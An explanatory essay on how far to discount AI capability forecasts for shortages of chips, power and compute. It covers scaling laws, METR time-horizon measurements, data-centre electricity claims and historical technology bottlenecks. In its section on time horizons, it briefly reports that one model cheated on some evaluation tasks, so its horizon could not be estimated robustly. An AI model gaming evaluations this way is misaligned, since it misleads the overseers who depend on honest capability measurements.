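# How much to discount near-term AI capability estimates for compute and scale bottlenecks

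## How AI capability estimates depend on compute

An AI capability estimate is a forecast that AI will be able to do a certain task by a certain date. Companies and governments plan around these estimates. A common reason to discount them is that AI development uses chips, electricity, data and money in very large quantities, and any of these might run short. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits progress even when the other inputs are plentiful. Discounting an estimate means moving its date later or lowering its probability. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will complete month-long programming projects by the end of 2027. Someone who expects a chip shortage might keep the 60% and move the date to 2029, or keep the date and lower the chance to 35%.

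Most of the expected shortages matter because they would limit compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without stopping, they would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days.

### What developers use compute for

Training compute is the computation used to make a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match examples or earn rewards. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that the training compute of the largest models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. At the time of the report, a single leading-edge training run occupied about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips.

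Experimental compute is used for small training runs that compare methods and for tests of existing models. Developers rarely publish a total for it, but the testing part is easier to estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes about 1,000 separate runs to measure one model on one set of tasks. Training experiments can use much more compute. A developer that tries 200 ideas, each with a thousandth of the compute planned for the final training run, has used a fifth of that run's compute before starting it.

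Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer questions and do work. Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference compute to roughly equal its training compute. Inference compute also affects what a model can do, since models tend to solve more problems when they work on each one for longer.

An AI developer's different uses of compute draw on overlapping supplies of chips, so a developer that runs short has to choose what to cut. Cutting experiments slows the search for better methods, while cutting inference leaves the model's underlying ability intact but means that fewer people can use it or that it has less time to work on each problem. Objecting to a capability estimate because "there won't be enough chips" is therefore vague unless the critic says which use would be cut.

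### Scaling laws and effective compute

Forecasters care about compute because of a regularity that researchers call a scaling law: as training compute rises, the error that a model makes on its training task falls along a smooth curve. In its simplest form,

$$E = a\,C^{-b}$$

where $E$ is the error above a floor that no amount of compute removes, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that researchers fit to data.

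If $b = 0.05$, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 11%. To halve the error, a developer would need $2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million times as much.

Steady progress along such a curve requires compute to grow by a constant factor each year. If a developer added the same number of chips every year, its gains would shrink because each addition would be a smaller fraction of what it already had. The industry can therefore have too few chips to sustain steady progress even while it is installing more of them than ever.

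Useful capability is harder to predict from training error than training error is from compute. Epoch AI finds that once performance on a task begins to improve substantially with scaling, it tends to keep improving predictably. If AI has made no progress on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI likewise does not derive a date for AI that can perform any cognitive task as well as a skilled person, because nobody knows how much more scaling that would take or whether it would also need new methods.

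Methods do improve, which brings in the other half of the calculation. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. If new methods reach last year's result with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times G$$

where $G$ is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and that efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows twelvefold in a year and 144-fold in two.

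Because the two factors multiply, if training compute stopped growing, effective compute would, on these numbers, still grow threefold a year instead of twelvefold. Even that growth might slow, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and Epoch AI points to some evidence that algorithmic innovations depend on growing compute. Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty and says that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute turns out not to be a bottleneck.

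### The time horizon

Besides effective compute, which describes the inputs to AI, a forecast needs a measure of capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced one of the most influential, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a stated success rate.

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. The task set it used up to mid-2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collected about four timed attempts per task from professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers succeed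 in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as a 60-minute task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI then gets the same tasks, six times each, and METR records every run as a success or a failure. Short tasks mostly succeed and long ones mostly fail. METR fits a curve through the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects how capable the AI is, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p = 0.5$. The 80% time horizon is the value at which $p = 0.8$, and it is always shorter.

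A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. METR measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that figure alongside an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points implies a success rate of about 66% on one-hour tasks and about 26% on eight-hour tasks. An estimate that gives a task length without a success rate is therefore hard to interpret. Someone who needs reliable work would have to wait for a later model than someone who can check the output and discard half of it.

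A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long the AI works on it. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task. An employee who already knows the code would often be quicker, so a two-hour task in METR's set is closer to two hours of a new hire's work.

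GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes. By early 2026, the leading models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five of the 228 tasks as at least that long. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR did not consider any estimate robust because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

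METR published its latest measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main result from reporting by The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new task set includes much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human completion times are estimates, so "about a week" is approximate.

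For forecasting, the growth rate of time horizons matters at least as much as their current length, and it seems more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times, which changed the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. Whether the horizons apply to ordinary work is a separate dispute. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

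### Extending the trend

The usual way to make a near-term estimate is to take the latest measurement and carry the recent trend forward. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it will be

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast, made on 14 January 2026, of the 50% time horizon AI models would reach by the end of that year. The best measured model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, with a 50% time horizon of about five hours. METR (2026) put the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. Thirteen months of growth at that pace multiplies five hours by 3.6, which gives about 18 hours for the end of 2026. Cotra's similar calculation gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent progress had looked faster than the long-run trend, so Cotra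 raised the central guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

By early March, Cotra thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure of about a working week lies between the two forecasts, near the top of Cotra's January range, though the comparison is loose because the task set had changed by then. The plain seven-month trend was too low by a factor of about two, and discounting it for scarce chips would have increased the error. One year is too little evidence to judge whether such discounts are wise, but in this case the size of the error depended mostly on which doubling time the forecaster chose.

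This calculation does not include chips, and neither does METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's statistical model does not use release dates either, so the exponential growth is purely a pattern that appears when METR plots the finished estimates by date. Models do not improve just because time passes. While METR's line was climbing, developers were multiplying their training compute every year, spending more money and finding better methods. Anyone who extends the line to 2028 assumes, usually without saying so, that these inputs together will keep growing about as fast as before.

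Epoch AI explicitly states its compute path, meaning the course of compute growth it assumes. It recommends trend extrapolation as the baseline for forecasting unless there is an obvious reason for growth to stop, and it says compute can stay on its exponential trend until 2030 as long as investment keeps growing. On this path, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models of 2025, on clusters that cost about $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power. The argument is somewhat circular, since Epoch AI expects investment to continue partly because the capabilities it predicts would be so valuable. That may well be right, but if capabilities disappoint, funding for compute could also fall.

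Figures in the same report show why no such path can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI expects the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the compute in the largest training runs. The largest run's share of the chips therefore roughly doubles each year. If that share starts at 2.5%, the largest run would need all the chips within five to seven years, unless runs became longer. Well before then, chip production would have to speed up or growth in training compute would have to slow. How soon depends on how many chips and how much power the industry can add.

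Departures from the trend can go in either direction. Epoch AI's list of the most credible causes includes a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and a shortage of chips or energy, but also the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress.

An expected shortage justifies a later date only if it pushes compute, or some other input, below the path the estimate already assumes. If chips were scarce while the trend was forming, the trend already includes the effect of that scarcity, and a forecaster who subtracts for it again counts it twice. The delay from a new or worsening shortage depends on how far growth falls, for how long, and how much of the loss developers can make up with better methods or by moving chips from one use to another.

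## Writing a bottleneck claim in a form that can be checked

To tell whether a shortage would push compute below the path an estimate assumes, a forecaster has to compare what developers need with what they can get. Many published warnings give only what developers need. A checkable claim has four parts: the input that will run short, how much of it developers will need by a certain date, how much they will be able to get by then, and the capability that will be late as a result.

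Here is an invented example, in gigawatts (GW), each a billion watts or roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor:

> By the end of 2028, the developer of the largest AI model will need 5 GW for training but be able to get only 3 GW. AI that completes month-long programming projects will therefore arrive in 2029 instead of 2028.

In 2029 anyone could check whether this claim was right and, if not, which part was wrong. The developer might have obtained 5 GW after all, or it might have reached the capability with only 3 GW.

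### Filling in the four parts

A bottleneck claim needs to be clear about what its input figure measures. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in June that data centres worldwide would need 132 GW in 2026 and consume 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) over the year. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) points out that the first figure is peak capacity and the second is energy used. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, 565 TWh averages about 64 GW. Someone who compared the 132 GW with a supply figure based on average use would wrongly conclude that about half the power was missing.

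The amount needed is a forecast, and it changes. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) expected data centres to use 980 TWh in 2030, and seven months later it expected over 1,200 TWh. A critic who forecast a supply of 980 TWh throughout would have gone from predicting no shortage to predicting one of over 220 TWh, only because Gartner raised its demand forecast. A capability estimate that needed only 980 TWh would not have had to change. A bottleneck claim should therefore use the amount that the estimate's own compute path requires, which may be well below what the industry would like to buy.

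A range is often better than a single number. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), has scenarios in which data centres use from 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. Demand also responds to scarcity. McKinsey's *Powering AI* lists high power prices among the things that could slow data centre construction.

The amount available should include every source that developers could use by the date. Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data centres will need 97 GW by 2028 and that supply will fall 70 GW short. Counting gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear projects at the data centres cuts the gap to 33 GW. T&D World's *Too Much Too Fast?* reports 78 GW of committed data centre demand and 36 GW of generating capacity in the pipeline for PJM, a grid operator covering 13 US states. Nobody can convert that difference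 into a delay without dates for both figures.

Critics most often leave out which capability the bottleneck would delay. Gartner (2024) predicted that power availability would constrain the operation of 40% of existing AI data centres by 2027. With a definition of "constrain", someone could count the affected data centres, but even a count of exactly 40% would not show that any AI capability had arrived late.

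### Five kinds of limit

The news site 404 Media called it "physically and economically impossible" to build power infrastructure fast enough for AI. That phrase does not distinguish between what the laws of physics rule out, what nobody will pay for, and what builders cannot do quickly. Each of these limits affects a forecast differently, as do long delivery times and missing knowledge.

A physical ceiling is a limit that no amount of spending can raise. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a given supply of electricity can support only so much conventional computation. A capability that needed more compute than such a ceiling allows would have to come from better methods or not at all. Today's chips use many thousands of times the minimum energy, so this ceiling should not affect a forecast for 2030. Other apparent ceilings rise over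 time, such as the number of chips available for the largest training run, which factories add to every year.

A cap on the growth rate makes the slope shallower. T&D World cites a fast-growth scenario from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which the US adds 16.4 GW of gas power a year through 2035. Between 2023 and 2025 it added 4 GW a year. If builders could never exceed that rate, the shortfall would widen by 12.4 GW every year, so a capability expected in 2032 would need a bigger discount than one expected in 2027. Likewise, if a cap cut compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year, developers would need two years to reach the level expected after one, and six years to reach the level expected after three.

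A low past rate is weak evidence of a cap, though, because customers may simply have ordered little. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) quotes the power consultant Rob Gramlich, who explains that utilities "got out of practice" during about 25 years when demand hardly grew.

Lead time is how long it takes to go from deciding to build capacity to being able to use it. Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, reports that buyers who order gas turbines today can expect delivery in 2032. Connecting to the grid can take up to seven years, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). A long lead time adds a fixed delay, after which growth can resume at its old pace. The delay runs from the date of the order, so a developer that joined the queue in 2022 may get its power on schedule.

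Figures for lead times are often worst cases. Lisay (2026), in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, says power constraints extend construction by "up to 72 months". Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that 50% to 60% of data centre projects would miss the one-to-two-year timelines developers are counting on, so 40% to 50% would meet them. The fastest substitute for grid power also limits the delay. Liu cites an analyst at Rystad Energy who expects generators made from old aircraft engines to get a data centre running in two years, for developers who care more about speed than cost.

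The limit on power is already partly a matter of price. Levitt and Giuffre, of S&P Global, argue that data centres will still get power despite grid limits, but that suppliers who can deliver it quickly will charge a premium. Whether buyers pay depends on what waiting costs them. Liu reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the revenue lost when a 1 GW data centre opens a quarter late at about $10 billion. At that rate, if a developer could open a year earlier by spending an extra $2 billion on generators, it would bring in $40 billion more revenue. Huang sells chips to these data centres and has reason to quote a high number, but even a tenth of that revenue would exceed the extra cost. A developer with few paying customers might still wait for the grid. When price is the limit, a capability is delayed until the price falls or the expected revenue rises far enough.

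Missing knowledge is the hardest bottleneck to put into a forecast, and it is part of why Epoch AI gives no date for AI that matches skilled people at every cognitive task. A critic who expects this kind of limit can't say how much is needed, and the wait could be a month or several decades. The forecaster has to spread the probability over many years instead of moving the date by a set number. Whether money shortens the wait depends on how many methods are missing and how easy they are to search for.

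One shortage can involve several of these limits. For a single developer, the turbine queue is a lead time, and perhaps a price, since the developer may be able to buy someone else's place. Trading places doesn't give the industry as a whole any more turbines, so factories' annual turbine capacity is a cap on its growth until someone builds more factories or finds a substitute.

### What the best system can do and how many people can use it

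For years, a shortage can limit how many people can use the best AI system, and how much they can use it, without changing when a capability is first reached.

Suppose a developer plans to have a million chips, with 200,000 for a 100-day training run and 800,000 for inference, but can power only 700,000. If it takes the whole cut from inference, training finishes on time and customers get 37.5% less service than planned. If it instead spreads the same cut proportionally across both uses, training has 140,000 chips and takes 143 days, so the model is about six weeks late.

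The property company JLL reports that training drove most AI demand in data centres in 2025 and that inference could overtake it in 2027. As inference grows, developers who run short of compute can cut more of it before they touch training. This protects capability progress only partly, because some capabilities depend on plentiful inference compute, and much current training has a model attempt tasks repeatedly, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Cutting service to customers would also reduce the revenue that helps pay for the next model.

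Interruptible power is less of a problem for training than for serving customers. Fortune (2026) reports that some data centres may have to accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain. A training run can save its progress and resume, so if the power were off 5% of the time, a 100-day run would take about 105 days. To keep serving customers during an interruption, another data centre would have to take over.

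### Two headlines, rewritten

In June 2026, TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* carried the warning that "power demands may halt AI advances within the next few years". The report behind it is Gartner's June forecast, which has data centres needing 290 GW in 2030 and consuming over 1,200 TWh. Gartner does call the grid supply insufficient for future construction. But its announcement gives no figure for that supply, mentions no AI capability, and does not predict a halt. If consumption did pass 1,200 TWh, data centres would be using more than twice as much electricity as in 2026. In checkable form, the claim would be:

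> By the end of 2030, data centres worldwide will need 290 GW of capacity, and grids and on-site generators together will supply only S GW. AI that completes month-long programming projects will therefore arrive N months later than it would have with the full 290 GW.

Gartner's forecast gives no values for S and N, and without S the claim supports no discount. Growth would halt only if S were no higher than the capacity already running at that point. A milder shortage is easier to imagine, and it would delay growth instead. Going from 132 GW to 290 GW in four years means growing by about 22% a year, so if S were 232 GW, a fifth below 290 GW, capacity in 2030 would be a little over a year behind the forecast.

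That delay would apply to data centres of all kinds. AI servers account for 31% of data centre electricity in 2026, and a 5 GW training run would need less than 2% of the 290 GW. The developer could probably outbid other users for that much, although it would also need power for experiments. A shortage of this size could justify moving an estimate of availability by about a year, and a capability estimate by zero to one year.

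The second headline, TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, is from November 2026. According to the article, the gap "could bring the AI boom to a grinding halt by 2030". The 10x figure almost certainly comes from the insurance broker Howden, whose analysis Lisay covered on the same day. Howden compared growth rates. Arshad reports that power to US data centres has risen by an average of 19% a year since 2000, and grid capacity by 2%. TechRadar turned this into demand at ten times current capacity, which cannot be right because data centres took only about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025.

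A small user's power consumption can grow faster than a large grid for a long time, as that of data centres has since 2000. If both growth rates continued and data centres took all their power from the grid, their share would reach about 11% in 2030 and 100% in the mid-2040s. Other customers would run short well before the mid-2040s, but these growth rates alone would not cause a halt in 2030.

Howden's analysis also contains a more useful calculation, which needs only an ending:

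> If US data centres keep growing at their current rate and take no more than 5% of grid capacity, they will need about 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030. They will have only X GW, so AI that completes month-long programming projects will arrive N months late.

Howden estimates that the 110 GW is up to 58% of what data centres would need, which makes the total about 190 GW, with 80 GW from the grid. One candidate for X is the 22.5 GW of new on-site supply that the energy analysts at Enverus forecast for 2026 to 2030, as Haubert (2026) reports. Data centres would then have about 102 GW and be roughly three and a half years behind a path of 19% annual growth. If they took 10% of grid capacity instead of 5%, they would have about 182 GW and be three months behind.

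Nearly all of the discount therefore depends on the 5% condition, which the headline omits. EPRI's range of 9% to 17% suggests that data centres will exceed 5%, though it measures electricity used, not capacity. Local opposition might limit their growth. Arshad reports that on 3 November voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The 22.5 GW is also a forecast of what operators will build, and they could build more if they were refused grid connections.

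Three and a half years is thus a pessimistic figure for American data centre capacity. The delay to a capability would be shorter if developers put training first or built abroad. It could be longer if the estimate assumed that power for AI would grow faster than 19% a year, because the 110 GW would then be too low.

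## What other technologies show about how long bottlenecks last

Holding American data centres to 5% of grid capacity would delay them by three and a half years only if nobody found a way round the limit. People have predicted lasting limits for many other technologies, often long enough ago that we now know what happened. Some limits lasted for decades, some lasted a few years, and some never slowed anything. A forecaster can use this history to make a starting estimate of how long a bottleneck will last, then adjust it for specific evidence about chips or power.

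### Limits that lasted

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. From Intel's 80386 of 1985 to the Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, clock speeds rose about 200-fold, according to *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors. Engineers could do this without overheating the chips because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974: smaller transistors can run at a lower voltage. The power that a chip uses is roughly

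$$P = \alpha\,C\,V^2 f$$

where $\alpha$ is how often a typical transistor switches, $C$ is the total capacitance of the transistors, $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make each transistor 1.4 times narrower. Twice as many fit on the chip, each with 1.4 times less capacitance, so $C$ rises 1.4-fold. The clock can also run 1.4 times faster. If the voltage falls by a factor of 1.4, $V^2$ halves and the chip uses the same power as before. If the voltage stays where it was, the power doubles.

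By the mid-2000s the voltage had almost stopped falling. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two reasons: engineers struggled to get below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. The fastest desktop chips ran at 3.8 billion steps a second in 2004 and about 6 billion twenty years later.

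The industry's own planners did not predict this. In 2005 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chipmakers wrote together, still projected that clock speeds would grow about 17% a year until 2022, a 14-fold rise. The 2007 edition cut the rate to 8%, and the 2011 edition cut it to 4%. These numbers were partly targets, so they may overstate what engineers expected.

The limit on processor clock speed has lasted for twenty years, but chipmakers worked around it by putting several processors on each chip. Computers kept getting faster at any work that programmers could split into parallel pieces, which includes training neural networks. A forecast that treated the clock-speed limit as a limit on computing overall would have been far too low.

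The airspeed record has stood even longer. On 28 July 1976, two US Air Force officers flew an SR-71 spy plane at 2,194 mph (FAI, *Eldon Joersz*, 2016). According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record had grown by 129 mph a year from 1956. Extending that trend from 1976 would have predicted a record of about 8,600 mph by now.

Physics did not stop aircraft from beating the SR-71's speed record. NASA's rocket-powered X-15 reached 4,520 mph in 1967, though it did not qualify for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. The SR-71's own airframe could go faster with new engines, according to *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, argues that the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody had enough economic or political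 reason to develop a better one. Satellites had taken over much of the SR-71's photography, and *The Case Against Resurrecting the Mach 3 SR-71 Blackbird* (Roblin, 2026) argues that drones can now do high-speed research more cheaply.

Fusion power has disappointed forecasters for seventy years. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration plant by about 1990 with the largest effort, and none ever if spending stayed near its existing level. Congress chose something close to the lower level. Each trial is also very slow. The international reactor ITER, which its members agreed to build in 2006, was supposed to start in 2016, and its 2024 schedule has research operation beginning in 2034. Researchers have made real progress.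 In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from fuel that its lasers had hit with 2.05. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power company sells electricity from fusion.

Nuclear fission plants have worked since the 1950s, but in the US they became more expensive to build. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows that the cost of electricity from new American plants doubled or tripled, and that official and expert cost forecasts were about three times too low for several decades. More recently, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected two new reactors to cost about $14 billion and start by 2017, but they cost over $30 billion and started in 2023 and 2024. Safety rules changed while earlier plants were under construction, designs differed from site to site, and utilities ordered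 so few reactors after the 1970s that builders had little chance to learn.

Drug research faced a different kind of lasting limit, in which companies kept producing new drugs, but only by spending far more on each one. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but in the sixty years before that, a forecaster who looked only at research budgets would have expected many more new drugs than were approved.

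### Limits that people got round

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers have predicted its end many times. Manufacturers print circuits with light, and a common argument in the 1980s was that the light's wavelength was too long to print features much smaller than one micrometre. Manufacturers moved to shorter wavelengths, put water between the lens and the chip, and eventually adopted extreme ultraviolet light. Transistor counts rose from 2,300 in Intel's 4004 in 1971 to 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 51 years, although part of the increase came from larger chips.

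Official forecasters underestimated solar power in the same way. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 GW of solar panels in 2030, but it reached that total by 2016. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra in which official forecasters predict each year that growth will level off, and it keeps continuing. United Nations forecasters also repeatedly and wrongly expected falling birth rates to flatten.

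Solar panel prices rose in the mid-2000s because manufacturers ran short of purified silicon, and rose again in 2021 for the same reason. Both times, producers built more silicon plants and prices started falling again within a few years.

Extending the growth trend of solar power did not work well either. Farmer and Lafond noted that the trend would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, whereas an International Energy Agency scenario had it supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity and a much smaller share of energy, so the trend was much too fast. The agency's scenario was about twenty years too slow, since solar's share of electricity has been doubling about every three years and at that rate would pass 16% before 2030.

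In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat supply depended on nitrate from Chile, and that farmers would face a shortage within decades as the deposits ran out. He was right about the deposits, and his speech was largely an appeal to chemists to find a way to use nitrogen from the air. In 1909 Fritz Haber used it to make ammonia in a laboratory. The chemical company BASF tested thousands of possible catalysts in small reactors and opened a factory in 1913. Fertiliser from this process now helps feed roughly half of the world's people.

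American oil belongs in both groups. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to 5 million by 2008. Then companies learned to get oil out of shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Production passed its old record around 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. New methods did reverse the decline, but only after 38 years.

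In a well-known bet about scarcity, the economist Julian Simon let the biologist Paul Ehrlich choose five metals in 1980 whose prices Ehrlich expected to rise by 1990. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. All five became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. But metal prices were high in 1980, and tin fell sharply in 1985 when a cartel of producers and buyers collapsed. Ehrlich would have easily won a bet that started in 2000, since copper alone roughly quadrupled in price over the next ten years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900.

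A single bet on one decade is therefore weak evidence about scarcity. Longer records are better evidence, and Farmer and Lafond mention over a hundred minerals whose prices all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. Miners kept finding enough copper, but they did not make it steadily cheaper. If chips and power behaved like copper, they would never run out, but compute would still fall short of what most capability estimates assume.

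### Testing trend forecasts on many technologies at once

Individual cases cannot show how often trends continue, so researchers have tested forecasts on whole databases. Farmer and Lafond used yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. Their model is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. They put themselves in each past year, estimated $\mu$ from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to twenty years ahead and compared the result with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

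In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ measures how much the yearly change varies and $m$ is the number of past changes used. The $\tau$ term comes from shocks that accumulate. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from getting the average rate wrong, an error that grows every year. Actual squared errors were about twice as large, because a good year tends to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this, and the errors then matched the model well.

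With their numbers for solar panels, and 33 past changes, the corrected formula gives:

| Years ahead | Expected fall in price | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | factor of 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.1 |
| 20 | 7.4-fold | factor of 3.2 |

Over three to five years, the typical error is about as large as the expected improvement. The forecast was still useful. Starting from a price of 82 cents a watt in 2013, it implies about 27 cents in 2024, with a 95% range of 6 cents to $1.30. The actual price was around 10 cents, within that range.

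The same formula gives the chance that five years of progress will be less than half of what the trend predicts. That chance is about 30% for solar panels and about 5% for transistors, whose costs fell fast and steadily. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to vary more from year to year. For a technology that fits that pattern, the chance is 15% to 20%.

This is a reasonable starting expectation when a forecaster knows only that a technology has been improving. It comes with an equal chance of beating the trend by half. It already includes ordinary bottlenecks, since the technologies in the database also had shortages, strikes and price spikes. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

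A flat year or two is weak evidence that a technology has reached a limit. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracks the best available electronic components in 29 categories. About 78% of the periods of substantial improvement lasted a single year. Over the three years from the start of an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the gain on average. Starting the window at an advance inflates the second figure, but progress still came in jumps separated by pauses. In a larger set of 204 categories, adding data about products and competition did not improve forecasts of the next jump.

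These databases have a serious gap for anyone worried about a shortage of inputs, because production of the technologies in them usually grew exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A plain time trend did almost as well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the same on 51 technologies, because the two formulas give the same forecast when production grows exponentially.

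Wright's law and the time trend would give different predictions if production slowed. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. If production then takes four years to double, Wright's law predicts a 20% fall every four years, while the time trend still predicts one every two years. A chip shortage would create this situation, and the databases contain too few slowdowns to show which formula would be right. Lafond and colleagues cite some evidence for the time trend, from fields where costs kept falling exponentially although patenting did not grow exponentially. The historical tests therefore support extending a trend while its inputs keep growing, but they provide much less evidence about how far progress slows when input growth slows.

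Expert judgement has not done better than these simple formulas, at least for energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of 2019 costs against the actual figures. The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of six technologies, as CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* reports, but every method underestimated progress in almost all of them. Experts may underestimate progress partly because they fear ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in ten years.

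Six related technologies over one decade are a small sample, though, as one of the researchers acknowledges. Experts were instead too optimistic about nuclear costs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) likewise found a poor record among the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review*. Experts seem to have been too cautious about products that were already mass-produced and too hopeful about those that nobody had yet made cheaply.

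### Five features of the cases

Five factors might explain why some limits lasted: whether the scarce input had a substitute, whether funding continued, whether buyers wanted more, whether engineers could run trials quickly, and whether regulation determined the pace of progress.

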